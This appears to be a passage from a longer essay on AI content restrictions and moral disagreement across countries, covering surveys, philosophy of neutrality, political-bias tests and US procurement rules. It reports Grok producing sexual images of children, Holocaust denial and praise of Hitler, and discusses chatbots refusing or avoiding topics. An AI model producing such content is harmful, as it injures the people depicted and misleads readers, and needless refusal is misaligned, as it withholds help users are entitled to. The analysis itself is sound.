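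Chinese rules contain similar protections. The 2025 standard lists the unauthorised use of someone's likeness among its 31 risks, and Xinhua reports penalties for accounts that used AI to impersonate public figures by swapping faces and voices. These protections resemble the EU ban more than they resemble the same standard's clause on the nation's image. So it makes little sense to approve or condemn a country's restrictions as a whole. Critics of China can accept its rule on likenesses, and defenders of democracy have to check whom each new European or American rule protects.

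## Moral disagreement between societies

Asking whom a rule protects works well for fake nudes, which almost everyone agrees harm the person pictured, but less well for blasphemy. A believer may say that a cartoon mocking her prophet injures her, while the cartoonist says it injures nobody. If societies disagree this deeply about what counts as harm, a developer's ethics may be little more than the taboos of the place where it is based.

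### Facts, values and authority

People arguing about a cartoon that mocks a prophet may disagree about facts, such as whether it would start a riot. They may disagree about values, such as whether mocking a prophet is wrong even if nobody riots. Or they may agree that it's wrong but disagree about who, if anyone, has the authority to stop it.

Some disagreements that look moral are only factual. *Mind the Gesture* (2025) describes a collection of 25 common gestures and how people interpret them across 85 countries. A thumbs-up, for example, is friendly in the United States but has traditionally been rude in Iran. An American and an Iranian can agree that a company shouldn't insult its customers and still need different advertisements. A model with accurate information about the gesture's meaning in each country can satisfy both of them.

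It's also easy to confuse what a government forbids with what its people think is wrong, and the two don't always match. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test for AI models, grades the safety and the cultural appropriateness of an answer on separate five-point scales. The worst grade for cultural appropriateness covers answers that break local law, as well as those that inflame conflict between communities. A limerick about the king of Thailand could therefore get the worst grade for breaking the law, even if many Thais privately found it funny.

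### What people would let AI produce

Most people support free speech in general terms. Across 35 countries, a median of 59% said it was very important that people can say what they want without censorship, according to the Pew Research Center's *Free Expression Seen as Important Globally*. Support falls when pollsters ask about particular statements, and it seems to fall further when a machine produces them.

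The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank, published a survey of 33 countries carried out in October 2024. Averaged over several issues, support for free speech ranged from 54% to 88%. The Wire reported that a median of 90% would allow criticism of the government, although support was lower in some countries, including India, Pakistan and the Philippines. People were much more divided about allowing statements that offend minorities or their own religion, approve of homosexual relationships, or insult the national flag.

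In every country in the survey, fewer than half of respondents would let AI generate content that offends religious beliefs or insults the flag, and no more than 38% approved of deepfakes of politicians, according to FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*. Jacob Mchangama, who runs the think tank, told Latham, a reporter, that a majority in the United States would let a person insult the flag, but a much smaller share would let someone do it with AI.

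So people in very different countries agree more about AI than about speech in general, and they agree that AI should be restricted. This is some evidence against the view that cautious chatbots impose Silicon Valley's taboos on everyone else. But, as with the EU's nudification ban, popularity doesn't make a restriction right, and most of these respondents were judging a new technology.

Countries also don't fit on a single scale from strict to permissive. Venezuelans were among the strongest supporters of free speech overall but among the least tolerant of political deepfakes, while Indonesians were near the bottom in overall support but among the most tolerant of deepfakes. A developer that built one chatbot for liberal countries and another for conservative ones would misjudge both Venezuela and Indonesia.

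People's views on what AI should refuse to say don't show who they think should enforce the limits. Someone who says AI shouldn't insult the flag may want a law against it, or may only want companies to decline. The survey covered regulation separately, and in every country except Taiwan, the most popular choice was for governments and companies to share the job. Yet in a May 2025 FIRE poll of Americans, 69% were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. Many people evidently want limits on AI but distrust the only institutions that could enforce them.

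### Diverging values and shared ones

The World Values Survey has collected data on people's values in many countries since 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to test whether national values were becoming more alike. They put the answers to 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, took each country's average, and measured how much the averages varied.

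The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on whether homosexuality is justifiable, becoming 2.4 times as wide. The other questions with the largest increases were about euthanasia, children's obedience, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis called obedience an important quality in a child. In the latest survey, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

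The divergence matters for AI because word lists and cautious chatbots often restrict several of these subjects. But the questions were about how people should behave, not what a chatbot may discuss. A Pakistani who thinks divorce is never justified may still want a chatbot to explain divorce law to his sister. The spread also stopped widening in the last few rounds of the survey, so these figures give little reason to predict that societies will keep diverging.

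The best-known study of moral disagreement about machines is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players chose which of two groups to spare in a crash that would kill the other. The groups varied in nine ways, including size, age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing the road legally.

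Players worldwide strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones.

The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how strongly their players held each preference. They found a Western cluster, an Eastern one that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one made up largely of Latin American countries. Players in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for the young, and those in the Southern cluster had a much weaker preference for people over pets. The clusters mostly differed in how much weight they gave to shared concerns. Societies may often disagree about speech in the same way, since those that ban blasphemy and those that allow it can both value open debate and respect for believers.

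The players chose to take part and were probably younger and keener on technology than their neighbours. Each dilemma also forced them to favour one group. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) found that this format produced much of the apparent preference for unequal treatment. When people could also choose to treat everyone equally, most did. Surveys about forbidden content could have the same problem if they offer only "allow" and "forbid", because many people might prefer an answer with a warning.

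A rule doesn't have to follow even a strong majority preference. Germany's official ethics commission on automated driving had already said that cars must not choose victims by age, which conflicts with one of the three preferences that players shared most widely. Awad and colleagues thought policymakers could reasonably side with the commission if they were ready to explain why.

### How people judge the same AI output

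Developers often rely on human raters to decide which answers are unsafe, so it matters whether raters from different cultures agree. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 records and found only eight datasets that recorded both where raters came from and their age, sex or similar details. Some contained chatbot conversations or AI-generated images, and others posts by people.

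In six of the eight, a rater's culture helped predict her judgments even after the researchers controlled for those other details. But on average, culture accounted for only about 5% of the consistent differences between raters, so most of the disagreement was among people from similar countries. A developer that hired raters in every region and took a majority vote in each would still override many people's judgments.

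A small average effect can hide sharp disagreement about particular items. The researchers divided countries into four groups, according to whether their people are more traditional or more secular, and whether they put more weight on survival or on self-expression. They called an item "culturally sensitive" if exactly one group would probably judge it unsafe. For each group, they estimated the probability *H* that most of its members would call the item unsafe. They then calculated a score for each group:

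S = H × (1 − H₁) × (1 − H₂) × …

Here H₁, H₂ and so on are the probabilities for the other groups, and a score above 0.5 makes the item culturally sensitive.

One item was an angry comment telling the Catholic Church to "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found it harmful, while none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. The formula gives *H* = 0.98 for the first group and 0.002 for the second, so *S* is about 0.98. Raters from traditional countries weren't always stricter. A post congratulating Uganda on fighting homosexuality bothered 11 of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries, but only one of five from secular countries that put more weight on survival.

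In the four largest datasets that allowed this comparison, between 11% and 14% of the items were culturally sensitive. Some of them probably qualified by chance, because the method accepts groups of only three raters. If all three raters in one group object to an item and one of three in another does, the item scores 0.64, which is enough to count as culturally sensitive. With a cut-off of 0.7, the overall share falls to about 3%. Either share is large for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but in both cases most judgments are still shared.

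Agreement is wider still about broad kinds of content. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, asked 1,696 people in eight countries to rate the severity of 66 kinds of harmful post, such as one comparing people from a certain country to insects. People in different countries differed considerably over which kinds were worst. But when Saakyan and colleagues reused these ratings, every kind counted as unsafe at their usual threshold. Even when they raised the threshold to find disagreement, only two of the 66 were culturally sensitive. The 66 kinds came from social media companies' rules, so the list had already left out much of what people would argue about.

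### Agreement about images of child abuse

Sexual images of children are the clearest case of agreement. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024), who think AI companies restrict far too much speech, say that AI-generated child exploitation material must be "firmly tackled". In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X got Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that this produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children. Countries with very different views on sex, religion and free speech objected. Malaysia and Indonesia suspended Grok, and France's AI ambassador condemned its use for sexual deepfakes as "totally illegal" (Indonesia Tribune, *It's a Scam*, 2026).

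They still have to settle who is responsible. In July 2026, xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly making such images with Grok, while other plaintiffs were suing xAI, blaming the company. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes both sides. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce those it has. All of them can share the same values and still disagree about authority.

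### One model under three legal systems

In November 2025, French prosecutors widened a criminal investigation of X after Grok published statements denying the Holocaust, according to the OECD's *French Authorities Investigate Grok AI for Holocaust Denial Content on X* (2025). PBS reported that Grok had written in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus". According to DW, Grok later posted a correction citing evidence that the gas chambers had killed more than a million people.

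An accurate model would have avoided this trouble, since no country requires a chatbot to deny the Holocaust. But suppose a user asks a model to write a pamphlet denying it. Three countries' laws treat the pamphlet differently:

- **France** makes denying the Holocaust a crime.
- **The United States** generally protects denial as free speech, however false and offensive it is.
- **Russia** bans denying the facts established at the Nuremberg trials, but the same article of its criminal code bans spreading "knowingly false" information about the Soviet Union's conduct in the Second World War. In 2016, a Russian court fined a man who had shared an article saying that the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly invaded Poland in 1939. Both countries did invade Poland that September, under a secret agreement to divide it.

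France and the United States agree that the Holocaust happened and that denying it is vile, but they disagree about whether the state may punish denial. Russia's law also involves a dispute about facts, and the Russian government has an interest in how that dispute is resolved.

A developer that offers one model worldwide can choose from four simple policies. For the last row of the table, suppose the developer's own rule is not to help deny well-documented atrocities.

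| Policy | Denial pamphlet, user in France | Denial pamphlet, user in the US | "Who invaded Poland in 1939?", user in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest law everywhere | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses, or leaves out the Soviet Union |
| Loosest law everywhere | Writes it | Writes it | Answers fully |
| Each user's local law | Refuses | Writes it | Answers fully |
| The developer's own rule | Refuses | Refuses | Answers fully |

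Applying the strictest law everywhere lets the most repressive government decide what an American schoolchild learns about Poland. National laws can also conflict. Turkey has prosecuted writers, including the novelist Orhan Pamuk, over remarks about the mass killing of Armenians in the First World War, while a Swiss court convicted a Turkish politician in 2007 for denying that it was genocide. A developer that wanted to avoid prosecution in both countries would have to keep its model off the subject.

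Applying the loosest law everywhere would break French law, which France can enforce. Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, and prosecutors summoned employees to appear as witnesses in April, according to DW.

Local rules let each country keep its own law, and the developer can tell users when a law has shaped an answer, as the Oversight Board recommends. But a user in Moscow, who most needs the full history, would get the censored one. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't apply local rules, because it doesn't know where people will run the model.

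The developer's own rule works best for this pamphlet, because American law doesn't require anyone to write it and the evidence against its claims is overwhelming. The rule would be much harder to defend for blasphemy, because archival evidence can't show whether a joke about a prophet is wrong. It would also break the law in Russia.

Most developers would probably combine their own rule with local exceptions, so they need a way to decide which local laws to make exceptions for. The proportionality test helps, but France's law against Holocaust denial is still a hard case. In 1996, the UN Human Rights Committee upheld France's conviction of Robert Faurisson, a prominent Holocaust denier, partly because his statements could strengthen antisemitism. Under the committee's 2011 guidance, laws that punish opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil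 and Political Rights. The ruling and the guidance are compatible if France punishes denial as a way of inciting hatred, but a law that punished people merely for being wrong about history would violate the treaty.

### Whether disagreement shows that there are no objective values

Some people draw a stronger conclusion from all this disagreement, which is that nobody's taboos are correct because there is nothing for them to be correct about. The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the classic argument in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). It runs roughly as follows:

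1. Moral codes differ between societies, and between groups within a society.
2. Scientists disagree too, but usually because they have too little evidence about something that exists whatever they believe. Moral disagreements seldom look like this.
3. A better explanation is that people's moral beliefs reflect the way of life they take part in. People approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round.
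4. So there are probably no objective values.

The Moral Machine gives step 3 some support. Players in countries with greater economic inequality were more inclined to spare high-status characters, with a correlation of 0.41. People seem to have absorbed the social ranking they saw around them, although a correlation can't show whether the inequality or the preference came first.

Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, have several replies. Many moral disputes rest on disagreements about facts, such as whether a cartoon will cause violence. Others come from applying a shared principle in different circumstances, as with the gestures. Self-interest also distorts judgment, and a king has an interest in believing that it is wicked to insult kings. David Brink and other realists argue that if we set these cases aside, there may be much less disagreement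 left to explain.

Mackie anticipated the reply about shared principles. He thought people usually condemn something because it strikes them as wrong, not because they have derived that verdict from a general principle. The World Values Survey also counts somewhat against the reply about facts. People in Australia and Pakistan could learn far more about each other in 2020 than in 1981, but their views on obedience and divorce moved further apart. A realist can answer that one country learned something the other didn't, but people in each would claim that their own country was the one that learned.

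Realists also point out that philosophers disagree about Mackie's conclusion. If disagreement showed that there was no truth, there would be no truth about whether objective values exist. This reply defeats the crude argument that disagreement disproves truth, but it doesn't defeat Mackie's argument, which is about the best explanation of the disagreement. His argument makes realism less likely but doesn't refute it.

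Opponents of AI restrictions would gain little if Mackie were right. If there are no objective values, free speech isn't one either, and the complaint that a restriction is wrong has no firmer basis than the restriction. Bernard Williams made a similar point in *Morality* (1972) about people who infer from relativism that we should tolerate other societies. Such people treat tolerance as binding on everyone after denying that any value is. Mackie thought we should keep inventing moral rules, because people need them to live together.

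### Reasonable people who disagree

The American political philosopher John Rawls explained moral disagreement without denying moral truth. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that reasonable people who think carefully and in good faith will still reach different conclusions, because of what he called the "burdens of judgment". The evidence is often complicated and conflicting. People can agree about which considerations matter but weigh them differently. Moral concepts are vague in hard cases, and people's judgments depend on the lives they have led.

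Suppose two people are deciding whether a chatbot should help a novelist write a realistic suicide scene. They read the same inconclusive research, and both care about fiction and about vulnerable readers. One lost a brother to suicide, and the other got through her own depression partly by reading novels about it. Neither is stupid or wicked, and one of them may be right, but they may never agree.

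Rawls concluded that a state shouldn't use its power to enforce a whole religious or moral outlook that reasonable citizens can reject. It should rely on reasons that it could reasonably expect all of them to accept. On this view, a law against blasphemy is illegitimate if its purpose is to defend the truth of one religion, since unbelievers can't accept that purpose, but a law against inciting violence towards believers is legitimate, because atheists also have reason to want people to be safe in their places of worship. Whether the ban on a particular cartoon is legitimate may therefore depend on the reason for it.

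Critics reply that the argument depends too heavily on how Rawls defines "reasonable". He counts people as reasonable partly because they are willing to live with others on fair terms and accept the burdens of judgment. A devout ruler who thinks that the truth is plain and that error should have no rights is unreasonable by definition. Rawls would have to admit that his argument can't persuade such a ruler, though everyone else can still use it to decide how to treat each other.

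Rawls was also writing about a single democratic society, where his remedy for disagreement was an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same rules for different reasons. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that liberal countries should tolerate some countries that aren't liberal, provided they respect basic human rights and genuinely consult their people. By that standard, a developer might follow a local rule against gratuitous insults to religion in a country that lets people campaign to change it, but would have much less reason to follow a rule that jails the campaigners. Critics think even this concedes too much, because dissenters in such a country may have fewer freedoms than Rawls would accept at home.

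### Why being right isn't enough

Disagreement alone can't make a restriction censorship. If it could, a single man who wanted to trade in images of child abuse could turn the ban on them into censorship by objecting to it. A restriction can also be censorship when almost everyone supports it, as when a town burns a heretical book and only its author objects. Neither Wang and Göksel nor Cohen and Cohen mention disagreement in their definitions. But disagreement does raise the standard of justification, because a developer can't assume that the people it restricts would share its reasons.

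Even if a company somehow knew the moral truth, that wouldn't be enough to justify a restriction. Most people think adultery is wrong, and they may be right, but that doesn't entitle an email provider to read a married man's messages and delete those to his lover.

The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives a company with excellent moral judgment at most a limited claim to authority over its users. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that one person normally has authority over another if the other would act on the right reasons more reliably by following that person's directives than by relying on his own judgment. But Raz made an exception for matters in which it's more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. What to believe about God, whom to vote for and whether to leave a marriage are good candidates. A chatbot that withheld the arguments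 for divorce would be taking that decision away from the user, even if staying married were the right choice.

Authority to restrict other kinds of content can come from the rights of the people it targets. The email provider may block a death threat because the intended recipient has a right to protection, and that right doesn't depend on the provider's views about adultery or God.

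## Whether a neutral ethics for AI can be specified

A developer that doubts its authority to settle moral questions for its users could try to stay neutral on them. If a user asked about abortion, its chatbot would give her information and leave the judgment to her. Political philosophers have long debated whether governments should be similarly neutral between citizens' views of a good life, and they mean several things by "neutral".

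### Testing neutrality on abortion

Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), sets out the usual definitions for governments. Adapted to a chatbot, they are:

- **Neutrality of aim.** The developer doesn't set out to make one side more successful.
- **Neutrality of effect.** The chatbot's answers don't make one side more successful than the other, compared with some baseline.
- **Neutrality of justification.** The developer's basic reason for its rules doesn't depend on judging one side's view to be better.

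A developer can satisfy neutrality of aim and still give a very slanted answer. Suppose a user asks whether abortion should be legal. If most of the developer's customers oppose abortion, it could give only the arguments against legal abortion, purely to increase sales. Patten makes the same objection using the example of a government that establishes the majority's religion to strengthen its own authority, without caring whether the religion is true. Aims are also hard to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that officials may have several motives for one decision and needn't reveal them. The same is true of a company's staff.

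Neutrality of effect is much more demanding. Suppose 1,000 undecided people read a fair summary of the best arguments, and 600 come to support legal abortion while 400 come to oppose it. To be neutral in this sense, the developer would have to weaken the more persuasive case until the numbers matched, which would mislead readers. Patten notes that almost no policy is neutral by this standard, since even basic liberties make it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep followers. Most defenders of neutrality mention this version only to set it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

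To justify a chatbot's answers neutrally, a developer needs a reason that doesn't take sides. For example, a chatbot asked about abortion could explain the medical facts and the law where the user lives, then give opponents' argument that a fetus has a right to life and supporters' argument that a woman has a right to control her own body. The developer could defend this answer on the grounds that users should be able to make an informed choice.

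That reason is weaker when a user asks for the address of an abortion clinic. Someone who thinks abortion kills a person won't accept that the chatbot is merely supplying information, and someone who thinks it is ordinary medical care will see a refusal as obstruction. Neutrality is difficult here partly because philosophers designed it for disagreements about how to live, within limits set by justice, and the two sides of the abortion debate disagree about those limits because they disagree about who has rights.

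Patten prefers a fourth definition, neutrality of treatment, under which a government accommodates rival views equally, regardless of how they fare afterwards. He imagines a council that opens a field to any team sport. Softball players benefit more because there are too few cricketers for a game, but the council has treated both groups alike. By the same standard, a chatbot should write equally good essays for and against legal abortion, even if one persuades more readers. This is the most practical of the four definitions because outsiders can test it by making matching requests for each side.

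### The case that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI system can be completely neutral, for reasons that include these:

1. The ideal of neutrality itself favours particular values, such as tolerance.
2. There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderates also hold a political position.
3. Doing nothing helps whichever side is already stronger.
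4. Nobody can verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden.
5. Developers train models on text and human ratings that contain biases, and even a model that is neutral on average can give a biased answer on a particular occasion.

The second point is a good reason not to take the middle position on every issue, but a chatbot can describe three positions without adopting the middle one. The fourth shows that we may never know whether a model is neutral, but not that neutrality is impossible. The fifth is about present technology. The first and third are harder to answer, and together they make a convincing case that a model can't be neutral in every sense at once. Fisher and colleagues themselves accept that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who share the values behind it.

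They also quote Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system and one to the market.

| Level | Technique | What could happen when a user asks about abortion | Main drawbacks, according to Fisher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The chatbot declines to discuss it | Frustrates users and may keep them from learning their rights |
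| Answer | Avoidance | It states the current law but not what the law should be | Can confuse users, and stating the status quo can sound like approval |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable views | Long answers, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| Answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The biased content can still do harm |
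| System | Uniform neutrality | It gives the same answer in Texas and California | Can't tailor advice to the user |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It gives each user an answer that fits her own leanings | Reinforces what she already believes |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | Users may be swayed even when they know about a bias |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Different companies' chatbots lean different ways | Contradictory answers, and some of the systems may be unsafe |

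Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control over what they see. No technique meets all five criteria, because none that they rate as safe also gives users control. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but they match the dispute between libertarians and people who want developers to prevent harm.

The term "reflective neutrality" uses "neutrality" too loosely. A chatbot that tells both opponents and supporters of abortion that they are right treats the two groups equally only by flattering both.

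### Who decides which questions deserve balance

Before a chatbot can give a balanced answer, someone has to decide that the question has more than one reasonable answer, which is often a moral judgment. A developer who uses a rule to make this decision needs a reason to prefer that rule to others, so the same problem arises again (the regress problem).

In tests of four models, Fisher and colleagues wrote 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that a model should answer questions about them directly, without balancing. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually balanced its answers instead, giving several viewpoints in 68.8% of them, and avoided the question in another 16.7%. On 150 contested political topics, the researchers wanted balance or an openly labelled opinion. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's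 R1 took a side without saying so in 20.8% of its answers.

Fisher and colleagues call their choice of desired answers subjective. Most people would agree that a chatbot shouldn't be balanced about torture, but a government that rejects freedom of religion could correctly object that the test treats its view as unreasonable. The scores are also uncertain because GPT-4o both did the labelling and got the best score, and because the labels matched human judgment only about 75% of the time in a small check.

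Developers might avoid the moral judgment by having a chatbot give balanced answers to any question on which many people disagree. In *Political Liberalism*, a review of John Rawls's book of that name, Sandel (1994) tests this kind of neutrality on slavery. In 1858, Senator Stephen Douglas wanted the national government to take no position and let each territory decide. Abraham Lincoln replied that such neutrality made sense only if slavery wasn't a grave wrong. Americans were deeply divided over slavery, so a chatbot that balanced every contested question would have taken Douglas's position. Sandel applies the same reasoning to abortion. If a fetus has the moral status of a child, he argues, setting that question aside for the sake of agreement is a terrible mistake.

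Experts can settle whether human activity is warming the climate, but they have no comparable authority on whether a fetus has rights. If a chatbot relied on local law, it would treat homosexuality as an open question in one country and a settled one in another.

Patten answers the regress by treating neutrality as a "downstream" value, one that people adopt for reasons that aren't themselves neutral. His own reason is that people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own views, so the state owes no neutrality to someone who wants to take that opportunity away from others. A developer that adopted a similar reason would help people argue about abortion, but it would have no duty to write equally good essays for and against letting women vote.

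This approach answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't satisfy people who reject the starting value. A developer that uses it has to admit that its neutrality comes from a moral view.

### Why a developer might still try

Fisher and colleagues give several reasons for trying to make models neutral. A balanced answer leaves people free to decide for themselves and allows for the possibility that the developer is wrong. Research they cite found that biased models can change users' political decisions, even when users know about the bias. Across millions of conversations, such shifts could distort public debate.

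Perfectionists, who think a government may promote good ways of living, reply that we respect people by giving them good reasons, not by protecting their mistaken beliefs from challenge. On this view, a chatbot that honestly argues for a conclusion treats its user as an intelligent adult. That is probably right for a friend, and for some questions people ask a chatbot. It is less convincing when a company can change the conclusion for everyone overnight, and the user can't tell whether it did so because of the evidence.

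Neutrality also has drawbacks. Many people prefer a model that shares their opinions, and equal coverage can introduce misinformation when one side of a dispute relies on worse sources. So it is best to treat neutrality as Patten does, as an important consideration that stronger ones can override. For example, the false claim that abortion causes breast cancer doesn't deserve equal space just because it is common on one side.

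### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure neutrality

In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them by default to describe significant views fairly, give more attention to those with better evidence, and take no side on moral questions. The 2025 versions made an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, which the models should call wrong. The exception is sensible, but it is also an example of a company deciding which questions deserve balance.

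In *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI described a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The wording of the prompts ranged from neutral to emotionally charged, from both liberal and conservative perspectives. Another model checked the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
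- covering one side more fully than the other
- declining to engage without good reason

OpenAI found that its models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and were less objective on charged ones, especially strongly charged liberal ones. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed political bias. That figure is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about subjects other than politics. If a service gives a billion answers a day, 0.01% is 100,000 answers.

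Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the model's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. It says Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral words and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues such as abortion. But when the evidence is clear, Claude should say plainly what it shows.

Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for a Democratic policy and one to argue for the Republican alternative. A Claude model judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally good. This standard is close to Patten's neutrality of treatment.

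| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Even-handed answers didn't always include opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. That isn't necessarily a fault, because someone preparing for a debate may want only one side's arguments.

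Both companies wrote their own tests and used their own models as judges, but the choice of pairs to compare may matter more than who judges them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% in Anthropic's test but was far from even-handed in the Oversight Board's. Both results can be accurate, because Anthropic compared the two sides of American politics and the Board compared rulers. A model that treats Democrats and Republicans alike can still protect the king of Thailand more than other rulers.

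### The American order on "woke" AI

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that lets US government agencies buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", models should be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they shouldn't slant answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

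The order makes three kinds of complaint about DEI. The first is about accuracy, because an image generator changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The second is about unequal treatment, because a model refused to celebrate white people's achievements but celebrated other groups'. The third is that models incorporate certain concepts, including unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism". Researchers and voters disagree about several of these concepts, so excluding them means taking a side.

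The order does, however, allow partisan judgments that the user has asked for or can readily find out about, and vendors can comply by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt. These provisions are closer to what Fisher and colleagues call transparency than to neutrality.

Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued the guidance in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates the second principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must put both principles into new contracts for language models and ask vendors for their acceptable-use policies, technical summaries and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask for more, such as bias tests, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. The last item resembles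 the Oversight Board's advice on disclosure but leaves out changes made to please the US government.

In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Having officials do the evaluating instead has its own dangers, as the drafts of a standard contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA) showed. The GSA buys goods and services for much of the government.

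- A draft from March 2026 would have stopped contractors from refusing government requests because of their own discretionary policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*. Government users would have been free of many of the company's taboo lists.
- A June draft would have banned contractors from embedding ideological judgments through their choice of training data, fine-tuning or system prompts, according to the law firm Venable (2026). The government could also have tested models with benchmarks it didn't have to reveal beforehand, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains.
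- The final version drops most of this language, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time.

The order and the guidance remain in force. The Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff in May how to apply them. The GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The next day, the Pentagon said in a memo that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and supplied model contract language (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Vought's guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless his office extends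 it.

### Whether a demand for neutrality is a rule about content

An official enforcing a rule against ideological content has to read a model's answers and decide which ones are ideological. The rule therefore regulates content, even if its purpose is to stop developers from slanting it. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying that the phrase in the GSA clause "could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology was more relieved, and thought an official could still use the clause to put political pressure on a vendor, but less easily than with the earlier drafts.

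A rule about content isn't necessarily censorship. The government needs accurate tools, and a tax office can reasonably refuse to buy a chatbot that lectures people about politics. The order also doesn't regulate the private market, and it recommends hesitation about doing so. Chinese rules on political content, by contrast, cover any chatbot offered to the public.

Government purchasing rules can have the effect of regulation. If maintaining two versions is expensive, a company may sell everyone the model it built for the government. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that the Trump administration has pressed companies to remove instructions about diversity from their models. The US Supreme Court addressed a similar danger with grants in 2013, when it ruled that the government couldn't require groups that received AIDS funding to adopt a policy against prostitution, because the condition affected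 what they said outside the funded programme.

The order's disclosure option does better under the proportionality test than the clause's search for ideological content. A vendor knows whether it has published its system prompt, but it can't predict whether an official will consider a sentence about systemic racism ideological. If the answer changes with each administration, the safest course is to train the model to say as little as possible about race.

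### How a correction to Grok went wrong

xAI's changes to Grok in 2025 show how an attempt to remove bias can add some. Elon Musk had complained that Grok repeated the views of the mainstream media. In early July, xAI published new instructions telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The praise of Hitler followed within days, with Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

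xAI removed the line about political incorrectness, but later gave a different explanation. It blamed outdated instructions that had been active by mistake for about 16 hours. These told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to fear offending people who were politically correct. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each set of instructions contributed.

Grok's instructions steered it away from the views of a group of people instead of towards the evidence. A claim is "politically incorrect" because of whom it offends, which doesn't determine whether it is true. Requiring claims to be well substantiated should have helped, but matching the tone of hostile posts would have worked against that requirement. Testing Grok with matching requests about different religious and ethnic groups might have revealed the problem before users found it.

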